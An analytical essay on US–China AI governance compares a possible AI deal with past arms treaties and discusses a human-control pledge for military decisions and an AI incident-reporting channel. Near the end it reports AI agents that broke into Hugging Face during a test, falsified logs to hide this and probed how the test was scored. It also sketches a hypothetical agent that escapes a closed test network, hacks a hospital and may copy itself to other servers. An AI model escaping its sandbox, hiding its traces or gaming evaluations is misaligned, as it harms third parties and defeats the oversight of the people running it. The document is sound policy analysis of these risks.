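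Li Yan is more accommodating. She writes about finding a way to control the pace of development together, and does not say that China must catch up first. She quotes Wang Yi, the foreign minister, who wants countries to fit the brakes before they set off. That leaves room for a shared slowdown, though neither says how the two countries would divide it.

An agreement with identical wording for both countries can also bind them unequally because they are governed differently. Douthat remarked to Trump that China has the guardrail of a totalitarian state, where whatever Xi says goes. Trump said his own word was "pretty strong, but it's not quite that strong". A Chinese leader can order a developer to stop, while an American president may need a law or the company's consent. American critics of a deal could conclude that US companies would get out of it. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese critics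 worry that Congress or the next president could drop an agreement after China had made its concessions.

The concrete proposals so far do not address how far each country may advance. The Fudan scholar suggests starting with "mutually applicable" arrangements for reporting incidents, testing whether AI agents exceed their permissions, communicating in emergencies and keeping humans in control of critical systems. Bessent's plans for Shenzhen covered much the same topics. Both countries could adopt identical wording on these with a roughly similar burden, and neither would have to give up its lead or its chance of catching up.

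## How earlier arms treaties set limits between unequal rivals

Earlier arms treaties between unequal rivals covered weapons that were easier to count than AI models. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the SALT I agreement of 1972 set different limits for different parties. The Vladivostok accord of 1974 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 set the same limits for both sides. Whether the limits were equal depended mostly on what else each side had and on who had to approve the deal at home.

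### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

After the First World War the United States and Japan kept building battleships, which worried Britain, the strongest naval power. US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes convened a conference in Washington to stop the naval arms race (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022, *The Washington Naval Treaty*). The treaty of 6 February 1922 fixed the battle fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, with lower limits for France and Italy.

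The Washington Naval Treaty set long-run limits of 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan, according to the text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). Many histories, including Somogyi and Blanton's, round these to 500,000 and 300,000. At the start, the United States kept 500,650 tons, Britain 580,450 and Japan 301,320, so Japan began with 60 percent of the American tonnage but only 52 percent of the British.

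Of the five meanings of "equal", the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 came closest to a simultaneous halt. The parties abandoned their battleship programmes, and the tonnage ratio roughly preserved their existing ranks. Every party faced the same limits on any new battleship, which could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches.

Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American figure, while the US Navy had wanted to hold it to 50. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, the head of the Japanese delegation, nevertheless saw an advantage in the deal because it would limit Japan but also make the Americans shrink a fleet that threatened Japanese interests. President Woodrow Wilson's 1919 plan would have added more than fifty first-line ships to that fleet. In the worked example above, a halt hurts the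 follower because the follower is catching up. Japan had reason to expect to fall further behind, and a country in that position can gain from a halt.

Geography also helped Japan. Article XIX barred the United States from adding fortifications in the Philippines or Guam, and Britain from adding them in Hong Kong. An American fleet crossing the Pacific would have had no strong base near Japan, so Japan's 315,000 tons counted for more in its home waters than the ratio suggests. The article also applied to Japan's outlying islands, and Somogyi and Blanton list it among the clauses that Japan bitterly opposed. Many American naval officers disliked it too, because it left the Philippines and Guam exposed.

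The treaty limited the size of a cruiser to 10,000 tons but not the number of cruisers, and a new race in cruisers followed. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to stop it, and the powers did not agree on limits until the London conference of 1930. The treaty did limit each navy's total carrier tonnage, in the same 5:3 ratio, but the navies had hardly any carriers yet and could build up to their allowances. Each country could also turn two capital ships it would otherwise have had to scrap into carriers. Japan built *Akagi* and *Kaga* this way, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

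Japanese officers who wanted parity organised against the Washington treaty's ratio and gained influence over the navy. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would not renew its commitments, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. It had held back battleship building for more than a decade, but Japan, the weaker party, never accepted its lower limit as fair.

### SALT I, 1972

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty applied the same terms to both countries, allowing each two missile-defence sites. The five-year Interim Agreement froze their offensive missile launchers at unequal levels. Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) reproduces the text with a commentary.

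| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missiles at signing | 656 | 740 |
| Total at signing | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Most submarine missiles allowed later | 710 | 950 |

Either side could add submarine launchers only by dismantling older ones, so the totals could hardly change. The agreement gives no figures for land-based launchers. The parties promised to start no new fixed ones after 1 July 1972, and the figure for Soviet land-based launchers was an estimate. A practical advantage of a halt over a ceiling is that the parties don't have to agree on the starting numbers.

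The Soviet Union kept 38 percent more launchers than the United States. The Nixon administration defended the gap by arguing that the United States led in areas the agreement did not count, including multiple warheads, long-range bombers, overseas bases and technology in general, according to a *Baltimore Sun* editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972). The number of launchers mattered less to a country that could put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target.

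The Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov argued that his country's larger allowance was fair because America's NATO allies also had missile submarines and the United States could base its own abroad. In a statement reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), he said the allowance "only partially compensates" for this. The American negotiator, Gerard Smith, rejected the argument on 24 May and again on the day of the signing. The two governments signed the same figures without agreeing on why they were fair, and Washington and Beijing might be able to do the same.

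The 1972 SALT I interim agreement barred the United States and the Soviet Union from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the two delegations could not agree on what counted as a heavy missile. The Americans announced their own definition and said they expected the Soviet side to take it into account. The Soviet Union later deployed the SS-19, which was much bigger than the missile it replaced, and American critics complained that this broke the spirit of the agreement.

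The SALT freeze on missile launchers did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. The United States tested multiple warheads while the start of the talks was delayed for a year, about five years before the Soviet Union did, according to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*. According to the same entry, warhead numbers kept rising under the freeze, which seriously undercut the value of limiting launchers.

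### The Jackson Amendment and Vladivostok

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who specialised in military affairs, did not accept that better technology made up for fewer launchers. "You cannot freeze technology," he argued, according to the same *Sun* editorial. A treaty would hold down the number of American launchers for years while leaving the Soviet Union free to develop its own multiple warheads. The editorial put the Soviet advantage at 2,130 launchers to 1,710, but the figures in the agreement and its commentary give a Soviet total of 2,358.

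Jackson attached an amendment to the resolution by which Congress approved the Interim Agreement in September 1972. It asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit American intercontinental forces to lower levels than Soviet ones. The administration supported it after Jackson dropped a harsher proposal that threatened to abrogate the agreement if the Soviet Union pursued a huge build-up. The government endorsed equal numbers but still sought an advantage in technology, which the numerical limits did not cover. A Pentagon spokesman explained that, since the United States could not have more missiles, "we are recommending technological superiority".

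The amendment was only a request, but negotiators could not ignore it because a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. At Vladivostok in November 1974, Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed to limit each country to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which no more than 1,320 could be launchers for missiles with multiple warheads. Moscow gave up its demand to count American aircraft based in Europe. The Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty* (1979) lists that demand among the early disputes over what an equal total should include.

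The new total also had gaps. Negotiators argued for years over the Soviet Backfire bomber, whose range was in dispute, and over American cruise missiles. An American paper from November 1975, *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, proposed setting no limits on Backfire or the shorter-range cruise missiles for the time being.

By June 1979, when Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty based on these ceilings, the United States had 1,046 launchers for missiles with multiple warheads and the Soviet Union had 752, both still below the limit of 1,320. The Soviet Union had already overtaken the United States in land-based launchers, by 608 to 550, so Jackson had been right that the technological lead would not last. As in the earlier example, a common ceiling set above both sides' levels left the follower room to catch up.

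SALT II also required each country to come down to 2,250 launchers and bombers, which meant cutting 254 from the Soviet total at signing and 33 from the American total. Equal numbers had become a political requirement in Washington, but critics still disputed whether the treaty was equal. One said in *The United States and SALT* (1979), a televised debate, that it "only appears to be equal" and did not meet Jackson's standard. Such critics pointed, among other things, to the very large Soviet missiles, for which the United States had no counterpart. Carter asked the Senate to suspend its consideration of the treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and it never came to a vote.

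### The INF Treaty, 1987

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on the simplest equal limit, zero. Their treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, so the equal limit required Moscow to give up more than twice as many.

Reagan first proposed that both sides give up their intermediate-range missiles in 1981, when the Soviet Union had hundreds in place and the United States had not yet deployed any of its new ones in Europe. Moscow refused. From late 1983 the United States stationed Pershing II missiles in West Germany that could hit Soviet territory within minutes, while the Soviet intermediate-range missiles could not reach the United States. One Pershing was therefore a bigger threat to Moscow than one SS-20 was to Washington, which helps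 explain why Gorbachev could accept the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty even though it required the Soviet Union to give up more missiles. That imbalance was a selling point in the US Senate, which approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5.

The ban in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty did not cover missiles on ships or aircraft, or British and French missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union could each keep the nuclear warheads from the missiles they destroyed. The United States accused Russia of violating the treaty from 2014 onwards. Trump withdrew from it in 2019, during his first term, partly because its equal limits did not bind China, which he complained was free to build the missiles that the United States had given up.

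### What made a smaller number acceptable

Japan and the United States each accepted a lower limit than their rival's when they had advantages the limits didn't count. Japan was far from American bases, and the United States had bombers and better warheads. These bargains became harder to defend when the advantages lost their value or politicians at home stopped believing in them. Katō could defend 60 percent to his government in 1922, but later officers treated the figure as an insult. After Nixon accepted 1,710 American launchers against 2,358 Soviet ones and defended the deal at home, Jackson's amendment made it hard for any president to bring the Senate a similar bargain.

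Trump's refusal to let the United States fall to "a deep second position" resembles Jackson's argument, and an AI agreement that openly allowed China more of anything would probably meet the same opposition. Opposition could also arise in China, even though its leaders have no Senate to persuade. The Japanese officers who turned against the naval ratio did not win their case through elections. If Beijing accepted a smaller allowance of, say, computing power, it would want compensation, most obviously relief from export controls, which many in Washington refuse to trade.

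### Rubin's proposal and the limits of the analogy

This autumn Robert Rubin, Bill Clinton's treasury secretary, called on China and the United States to put aside their mutual distrust, address the risks of AI and learn from Cold War arms control. He was speaking at the Bund Summit, an annual finance conference in Shanghai. Global Times reported the call but did not quote him or name any treaty he had in mind. He had already discussed AI with the economist Huang Yiping at the 2025 summit, according to Peking University's *Sino-US Economic Relations, AI and Trade* (2025).

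In his reply, the Fudan scholar argued that Cold War arms control worked because both sides saw a common interest in preventing human annihilation. He added that AI governance cannot simply copy nuclear governance, because AI is a general-purpose technology, and that China "will not relinquish its right to develop advanced technologies". The 1922 treaty gives some support to his fear that arms control could entrench the existing gap, since it did that to Japan. But the Vladivostok ceiling left the Soviet Union room to catch up in multiple warheads, so his objection applies better to a halt than to arms control in general.

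The common interest he describes also made unequal numbers tolerable. By 1972 each superpower could destroy the other, and a few hundred extra launchers would not have changed that. Nobody knows whether AI has a similar point beyond which a lead matters little. War on the Rocks (2026) quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If Trump is right, no advantage elsewhere could make up for being second, and the two countries could not make the kind of bargain Nixon made.

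AI models are harder to count than missile launchers. A silo or submarine launch tube takes years to build, whereas anyone who has a model's file can copy it. The same model can also do more when its user gives it better tools or more computing power, so a limit on the number of models would be almost meaningless. Negotiators could instead count large data centres or advanced chips, the nearest equivalents to launchers, but developers would then try to get more capability out of each chip, much as missile designers put more warheads on each launcher. Chinese developers have already adapted to the export controls partly in this way.

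Governments owned the missiles that earlier treaties limited, whereas private companies build most frontier models. But the naval treaty of 1922 also bound private shipyards, because it covered any warship built "by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" a party. Those shipyards, however, were building for governments that wanted to save money by cancelling battleships. An AI company that stops training models risks losing customers and investors, so it has a strong reason to lobby against a limit.

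Civilian use is the hardest of these problems. The negotiators of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty faced a small version of it, because merchant ships can carry guns. They banned countries from preparing merchant ships for weapons in peacetime, except by strengthening the decks for guns of up to 6 inches. This worked in theory because a cargo ship doesn't need guns to carry cargo. But an AI model that finds software flaws so that the owner can repair them already has the skill an attacker needs. A strict limit on that skill would also take away its civilian use, and China and the United States would lose different amounts of business.

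War on the Rocks adds that cheating would be hard to detect, governments would hesitate to disclose what their systems can do, and fast progress and uncertainty about military uses make them reluctant to accept any limits. The political climate is also poor, because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. The article recommends voluntary confidence-building measures instead.

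American sceptics at the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) claim that China favours arms control on AI for two reasons: it is behind, and it intends to cheat while American law makes US companies comply. Japan was also behind when it sought a naval limit, but its interest in the limit did not make it a bad deal for the United States. The claim about cheating is an assertion about Beijing's intentions, and an agreement would need verification to address it. But much of the damage in the naval and SALT cases came from competition that the agreements allowed, in cruisers, carriers and warheads. Even if China and the United States both complied fully with an AI agreement, they would still compete in whatever it left out.

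Some of the danger from AI doesn't come from the rival government. Yang (2026) offers an alternative to the arms comparison in the title of an opinion article, *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*. A missile normally stays under the control of the state that built it, but a leaked model, or an AI agent acting outside its permissions, can harm both countries whoever made it. Each country therefore has some reason to want the other's precautions to work, even if the two sets of precautions are unequal.

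The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) asked in May whether the AI talks resemble the beginnings of nuclear arms control, which eventually produced verifiable treaties, or the long and inconclusive talks on cyber security. So far the cyber comparison looks closer. Like AI, hacking tools are software with civilian counterparts, and the September texts limit nothing that could be counted. The INF model, with a limit of zero for both sides, might still work for a narrow use of AI that neither government wants, such as letting a model decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The two countries could accept that limit without first settling who is ahead.

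## Human control over nuclear and military decisions

Human control over the use of nuclear weapons is the closest thing to a limit on AI that both governments have put in writing. Biden and Xi affirmed it in Lima in November 2024. Two years later Bessent announced a much broader pledge by Trump and Xi, covering military decisions in general, but he did so in a television interview, and Beijing has not published a matching statement.

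### The Lima statement, 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The next sentence, which is looser, says the two leaders stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". An official Chinese summary echoed the American text, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, so the report of the commitment doesn't come only from the US.

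Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. His briefing, The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), explains only part of how they reached it. He said the two sides did not have the agreement at Woodside a year earlier, and he would not speculate about what had changed in Beijing. A reporter reminded him that China had recently refused to sign a text from Seoul, which the reporter described as ruling out AI in nuclear launches. Washington had also spent months pressing Beijing to drop its resistance to nuclear arms talks. Asia Financial reported that the Geneva session on AI in May 2024 apparently didn't touch on nuclear decisions. Officials therefore probably negotiated the statement elsewhere.

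Sullivan saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons over to AI, but he defended the statement as a basic principle the two countries could build on. He called it nuclear risk reduction, meaning practices that help avoid mistakes and miscalculation. Arms control, by contrast, concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. When a reporter asked whether Trump's incoming team would carry out the agreement, Sullivan said he had no assurances.

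### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

On 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents wanted humans involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, which The Straits Times covered, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

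These rules differ in scope. A rule on "any military decisions" would cover a single shot, while one on "major military actions" would exclude smaller ones. A rule about launching an operation may not apply to anything after the launch. Bessent's pledge extends well beyond nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima, since an officer who only reads a machine's plan is in some sense involved.

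No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA. Trump, Xi and Putin did issue a joint declaration that day that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and all three governments published similar versions of it. Its four points concern nuclear risks, reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and international courts, as Ozimek (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*. None of them mentions AI. Trump and Xi may have left the agreement out because Russia was not a party to it, or because they had only agreed to it in conversation.

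Global Times reported that Xi used the bilateral meeting to call for AI to stay "under human control", but the call it reported did not mention armed forces. The Chinese foreign ministry's report did not mention them either, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

Xi had used the phrase at the White House in September about AI development as a whole. A US official thought his remarks reflected a growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). That concern is about people losing control of AI, whereas Bessent was talking about armies choosing to delegate decisions to it. Taken literally, Xi's wording is broader because it also covers civilian AI, and it would be strange if he meant to exempt his own army. War on the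 Rocks treats the September wording as an echo of Lima, but the wording doesn't commit the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to anything specific.

Bessent's version also calls for caution because he runs the Treasury, not the Pentagon. The White House did not answer a request for further comment before publication (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). The pledge may well be real, but Washington would find it hard to hold Beijing to it when only an American official has stated it publicly.

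### What would break the pledge?

TechRadar notes that the two governments still have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough. Size is a poor test of a major operation, because a raid by three hundred drones on an empty airfield could matter less than one torpedo that sinks a destroyer in the Taiwan Strait. Negotiators could define "major" by consequences instead, but a commander often can't know those in advance.

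A rule that covers only major actions also fails to prevent escalation in small steps. If an American system jammed a Chinese radar, a Chinese system disabled a drone in response, and each further response was slightly more serious, the two navies could be fighting within minutes without anyone having launched a major operation. Sky News Arabia's *تفاهم أميركي صيني* warns of this kind of interaction between rival systems. Extending the rule to every military decision would cover these smaller steps, but it would also forbid a warship's guns to fire automatically at an incoming missile when the crew has only seconds to react. Either navy seems unlikely to agree to that, so the presidents probably had the narrower rule in mind, though they may not have had a specific version in mind.

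Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each attack. If a commander approved a campaign against coastal defences and software then selected and attacked 400 targets over the next twelve hours, the operation would satisfy Bessent's last formulation because a human launched it, even though software made all 400 decisions to kill or destroy.

If one officer must confirm every strike, that officer has 108 seconds for each. Ten officers sharing the work would have 18 minutes per target, which might be enough to look at the evidence. Human control over a campaign therefore depends partly on how many trained people an army assigns to review strikes, and a pledge that only requires a human to be "involved" doesn't affect that number.

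An officer with 108 seconds will probably accept most of what the software recommends. People tend to trust automated recommendations even when they are wrong (*automation bias*). Sky News Arabia points out that approval can become a formality if the officer lacks the time or independent information to review a recommendation. To have real control, the officer would have to understand why the system chose the target, weigh the risks and be able to refuse. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure unless their governments clearly define which decisions humans must make.

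Under one standard of human control, a commander who accepts a software recommendation under time pressure is in control only if he could realistically have rejected it. The rate at which officers reject recommendations is a rough indicator of this. If they approved all 400 recommended targets, either the software was extraordinarily good or nobody was really checking it. An army could measure this rate in its own exercises, but it would be reluctant to show the results to a rival.

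The same problem affects the Lima statement, which covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. If a president orders a launch because an AI system has wrongly reported incoming missiles, a human has still controlled the decision. War on the Rocks cites research in which some large language models, including one from DeepSeek, were more likely to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. It also mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran. Human control offers some protection against such errors, but only if the person deciding has a reason to doubt the information.

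### Why both sides can accept the same rule

The pledge is vague, but it restricts a use of AI, so nobody has to measure how capable either country's models are, and neither country gives up its competitive position. The need for such measurements and concessions makes other equal limits hard to agree on. Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he insisted that the United States must stay ahead.

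The pledge would apply to armed forces and does not bind either country's frontier models. OpenAI and DeepSeek could train and release whatever they liked under it. Much of the software that armed forces use, such as programs that pick out vehicles in drone footage, isn't a frontier model.

In the nuclear case, each leader also has a selfish reason to comply. A president who let a machine launch missiles would give away his most important power and risk a war he didn't choose. He would want to keep that decision in human hands whatever his rival did, so the prisoner's dilemma that Li Yan described for the AI race mostly doesn't apply here.

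A country that feared a surprise attack on its leaders might want a system that could retaliate without them. China has more reason for this fear than the United States because its arsenal is smaller. Asia Financial cites an American estimate from 2023 of 500 operational Chinese warheads, compared with 1,770 deployed by the United States. This reason for automating retaliation should weaken as China's arsenal grows, and the Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. But the Pentagon also expects China to keep many of those warheads at higher readiness, which could leave its leaders less time to think in a crisis.

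### How speed could make the burden unequal

Speed matters more in conventional war than in nuclear decisions, and countries have less selfish reason to keep humans in charge. Both armed forces seem to want the speed that a strict rule on human control would take away. According to Frudd, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced plans on 30 September 2026 for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's AI and drone capabilities. Liao told VOA that the PLA has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and act faster than its adversaries.

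The public evidence is thin, consisting of an announced plan on the American side and an outside expert's judgement on the Chinese side. Neither shows how many decisions either military leaves to machines today, so nobody can tell from this evidence which military a strict rule would slow down more.

How much a rule requiring human control restricts each force depends on what that force had planned to automate. Promising that an officer will confirm each strike changes nothing for an army that already meant to do so, but it takes a good deal away from one that had planned to strike without waiting for confirmation. Distance probably matters too, as it did for the naval limits of 1922. In a war near Taiwan, American drones would rely on long communication links that China could try to jam. A strict rule would make a drone that lost its link break off its attack rather than proceed alone. Chinese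 forces operating close to their own coast might lose contact less often. If so, identical wording would restrict the United States more in that war, even though the rule doesn't depend on whose AI is better.

Domestic law could add to the difference. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills that aim to preserve human accountability and judgement as the US military adopts AI, but Congress has not passed them. If it did, American commanders would have to follow a statute as well as the presidents' understanding. Critics in Washington could then argue, as they do about other limits, that only one side would comply. That argument would be hard to settle, because an outsider who sees a drone attack can't tell whether an officer approved it.

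### Is a declaration without definitions worth having?

The best precedent for such a declaration is the sentence on nuclear war that the three leaders repeated in Shenzhen. Reagan used it in 1984, and the United States and the Soviet Union adopted it jointly in 1985, two years before they signed the INF Treaty. Nobody can show that the sentence led to the treaty, but it has lasted for four decades and gave three leaders who agree on little wording they could all accept. A shared statement on human control could give later negotiators a starting point. War on the Rocks argues that when rivals share expectations about behaviour, a departure from them can be an early warning.

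The precedent also supports the sceptics. Daryl Kimball, head of the US-based Arms Control Association, called the reaffirmation positive but added, "We need much more than rhetoric." Putin acknowledged nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Voluntary measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement.

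The lack of definitions in the military pledge could lead to a dispute like the one over "heavy" missiles after SALT I. If a Chinese system attacked 400 targets on one approval, Washington could call it a violation while Beijing sincerely believed it had complied. The Lima statement carries less of this risk because launching a nuclear weapon is a rare and distinct act, and both governments put the commitment in writing.

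Liao complains that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war, and says "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price." American and Chinese officers could begin with the cases above. Without revealing what their systems can do, they could tell each other, for instance, whether they think one approval covers a whole campaign. If both said yes, the rule would restrict very little, but each side would at least know what the other had promised.

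## A channel for reporting AI incidents

Besides the nuclear pledge, China and the United States have agreed in writing to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Each government would promise only to warn the other when something goes badly wrong. The channel would not restrict what developers in either country may build. As of early December 2026, neither government has announced that the channel is working.

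### What the two governments agreed

Bessent proposed the channel to He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters that it would cover AI incidents that could threaten national security but did not explain how it would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). By the next day, Beijing had not said whether it accepted (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

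Beijing had agreed by the end of that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a sentence about the channel from each government, and neither sentence mentions national security or defines an incident. In November Bessent spoke of "serious incidents", which EconoTimes interpreted in *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) as incidents involving each country's own models.

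A case from 2025 shows why the definition matters. That November, Anthropic disclosed that a suspected Chinese state-linked group had used its Claude model to automate a spying campaign against roughly 30 organisations (Khalid, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*). If the channel covered every serious incident involving an American model, Washington would have to alert Beijing to an operation it suspected Beijing of running. The negotiators were presumably thinking of accidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that incidents fall into two categories: accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. The two governments could limit the channel to accidents, but they haven't said they will.

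Bessent planned to discuss the channel with He again in Shenzhen, according to the L.A. Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Bessent's remarks the week before had included no start date or procedure for handling alerts, EconoTimes noted.

The heads of two American AI companies want an incident-reporting system that includes more countries. On 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for fast, shared incident reporting. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that countries start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then learn to verify each other's commitments, and finally build a global alert system (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The US and China are instead starting with alerts, and only between themselves. The White House probably wants to keep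 the system bilateral. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

### What earlier hotlines achieved

The incident channel is a *confidence-building measure*, a voluntary step that makes rivals less likely to misread each other without limiting what they can do. The best-known example is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Washington used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation, according to War on the Rocks. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, in June 1967, the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow why, because the Soviet Union might otherwise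 have concluded that America was joining the war.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with smaller and more frequent dangers. It barred American and Soviet warships from simulating attacks on each other, and officers from the two navies met every year to discuss violations. In 1987 the two countries agreed to add permanent centres for exchanging messages about nuclear risks, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber crises. Barack Obama used this link in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. The warning got through, but such measures work better against mistakes, and War on the Rocks doubts that they deter a government that means to do harm.

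The record between the United States and China is worse. In 1999 American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident, and US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts afterwards, Lim and Kok recall. In February 2023 China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, according to the Pentagon. A working line is of little use if the other government refuses to talk while it is angry. The Belgrade case is a discouraging precedent because the Americans were calling to explain a mistake that had hurt China, which is the kind of call the AI channel is meant for.

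Officials are more likely to answer a call about an AI incident if they already know the caller, so regular meetings might help. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that such forums last when the meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in attending. The Geneva talks of 2024 met none of these conditions very well, and they ended when the American administration changed.

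### How an alert might work

Suppose an American developer is testing an AI agent's hacking skills on a Saturday evening in December. The agent is meant to attack practice machines on a closed network, but it gets onto the internet and breaks into the servers of a hospital in Chengdu, mistaking them for part of the exercise. By 9 p.m. in Washington, which is 10 a.m. on Sunday in Chengdu, the hospital can no longer open its patient records.

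In the Chengdu case, the hospital sees an attack coming from rented servers in the United States and calls the Chinese authorities, but the developer may not yet know that its agent is responsible. A similar delay occurred in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, between the 11th and 13th. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents had probably done it until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). VOA notes that the agents had also falsified logs to hide their activity. With a delay like that, the first call in the Chengdu case would have to come from Beijing, so the channel should let a government ask whether an attacking agent comes from the other country, as well as give warnings.

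If the developer does notice within the hour, it still has to tell the US government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. An official must then decide whether this incident is serious enough to pass on. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expects the channel to focus on incidents that cause major physical damage or economic losses, and gives the example of a hospital that has to close because an AI system attacked its computers by accident. By that standard, the US might not have to call if the agent had merely copied a few files from a university. Triolo's threshold may be lower, because he thinks unauthorised access to a website in the other country is a likely trigger.

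Someone then has to call the other government, and neither side has publicly named a contact. Bessent and He lead the talks, but neither is the right person to explain at short notice how an agent escaped from a test. Triolo suggests giving the job to dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the existing AI safety institutions. On the American side that would probably mean CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Sisson thinks both presidents should be told quickly if the agent has reached a nuclear command system rather than a hospital.

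The caller would have to choose what to disclose, probably along these lines.

| Information | Would the American side share it? |
|---|---|
| Addresses the attack comes from | Yes, so that the hospital can block them |
| Whether a government agency ordered the attack | Yes, since this is the main reason to call |
| The agent's instructions | In outline |
| The software flaw it used | Uncertain, because American hospitals may have the same flaw |
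| The model's weights and full test results | No |

The software flaw is the hardest item to share. The hospital cannot properly repair its system without knowing about the flaw, but the same information would help Chinese hackers attack every American hospital that uses the software. The caller could first tell the hospital which machines to disconnect, then send the details once the software's maker has released a fix.

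Beijing then has to decide whether to believe the caller. An intelligence agency caught breaking into the hospital would also call it an accident, and a paper from CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University, warns that AI-enabled cyber incidents could easily look like intentional escalation. The developer could offer some evidence by announcing that it will switch the agent off at 9.40 p.m. and letting Chinese engineers watch the traffic stop. This would show that the caller controls the agent, though it wouldn't prove that the break-in was an accident. The demonstration would fail if the agent had already copied itself to other servers.

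A full explanation would take much longer than a first alert. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began, that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. The first alert should therefore contain what the developer knows about the attack, and an explanation of why it happened can follow.

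### More incidents or more disclosure?

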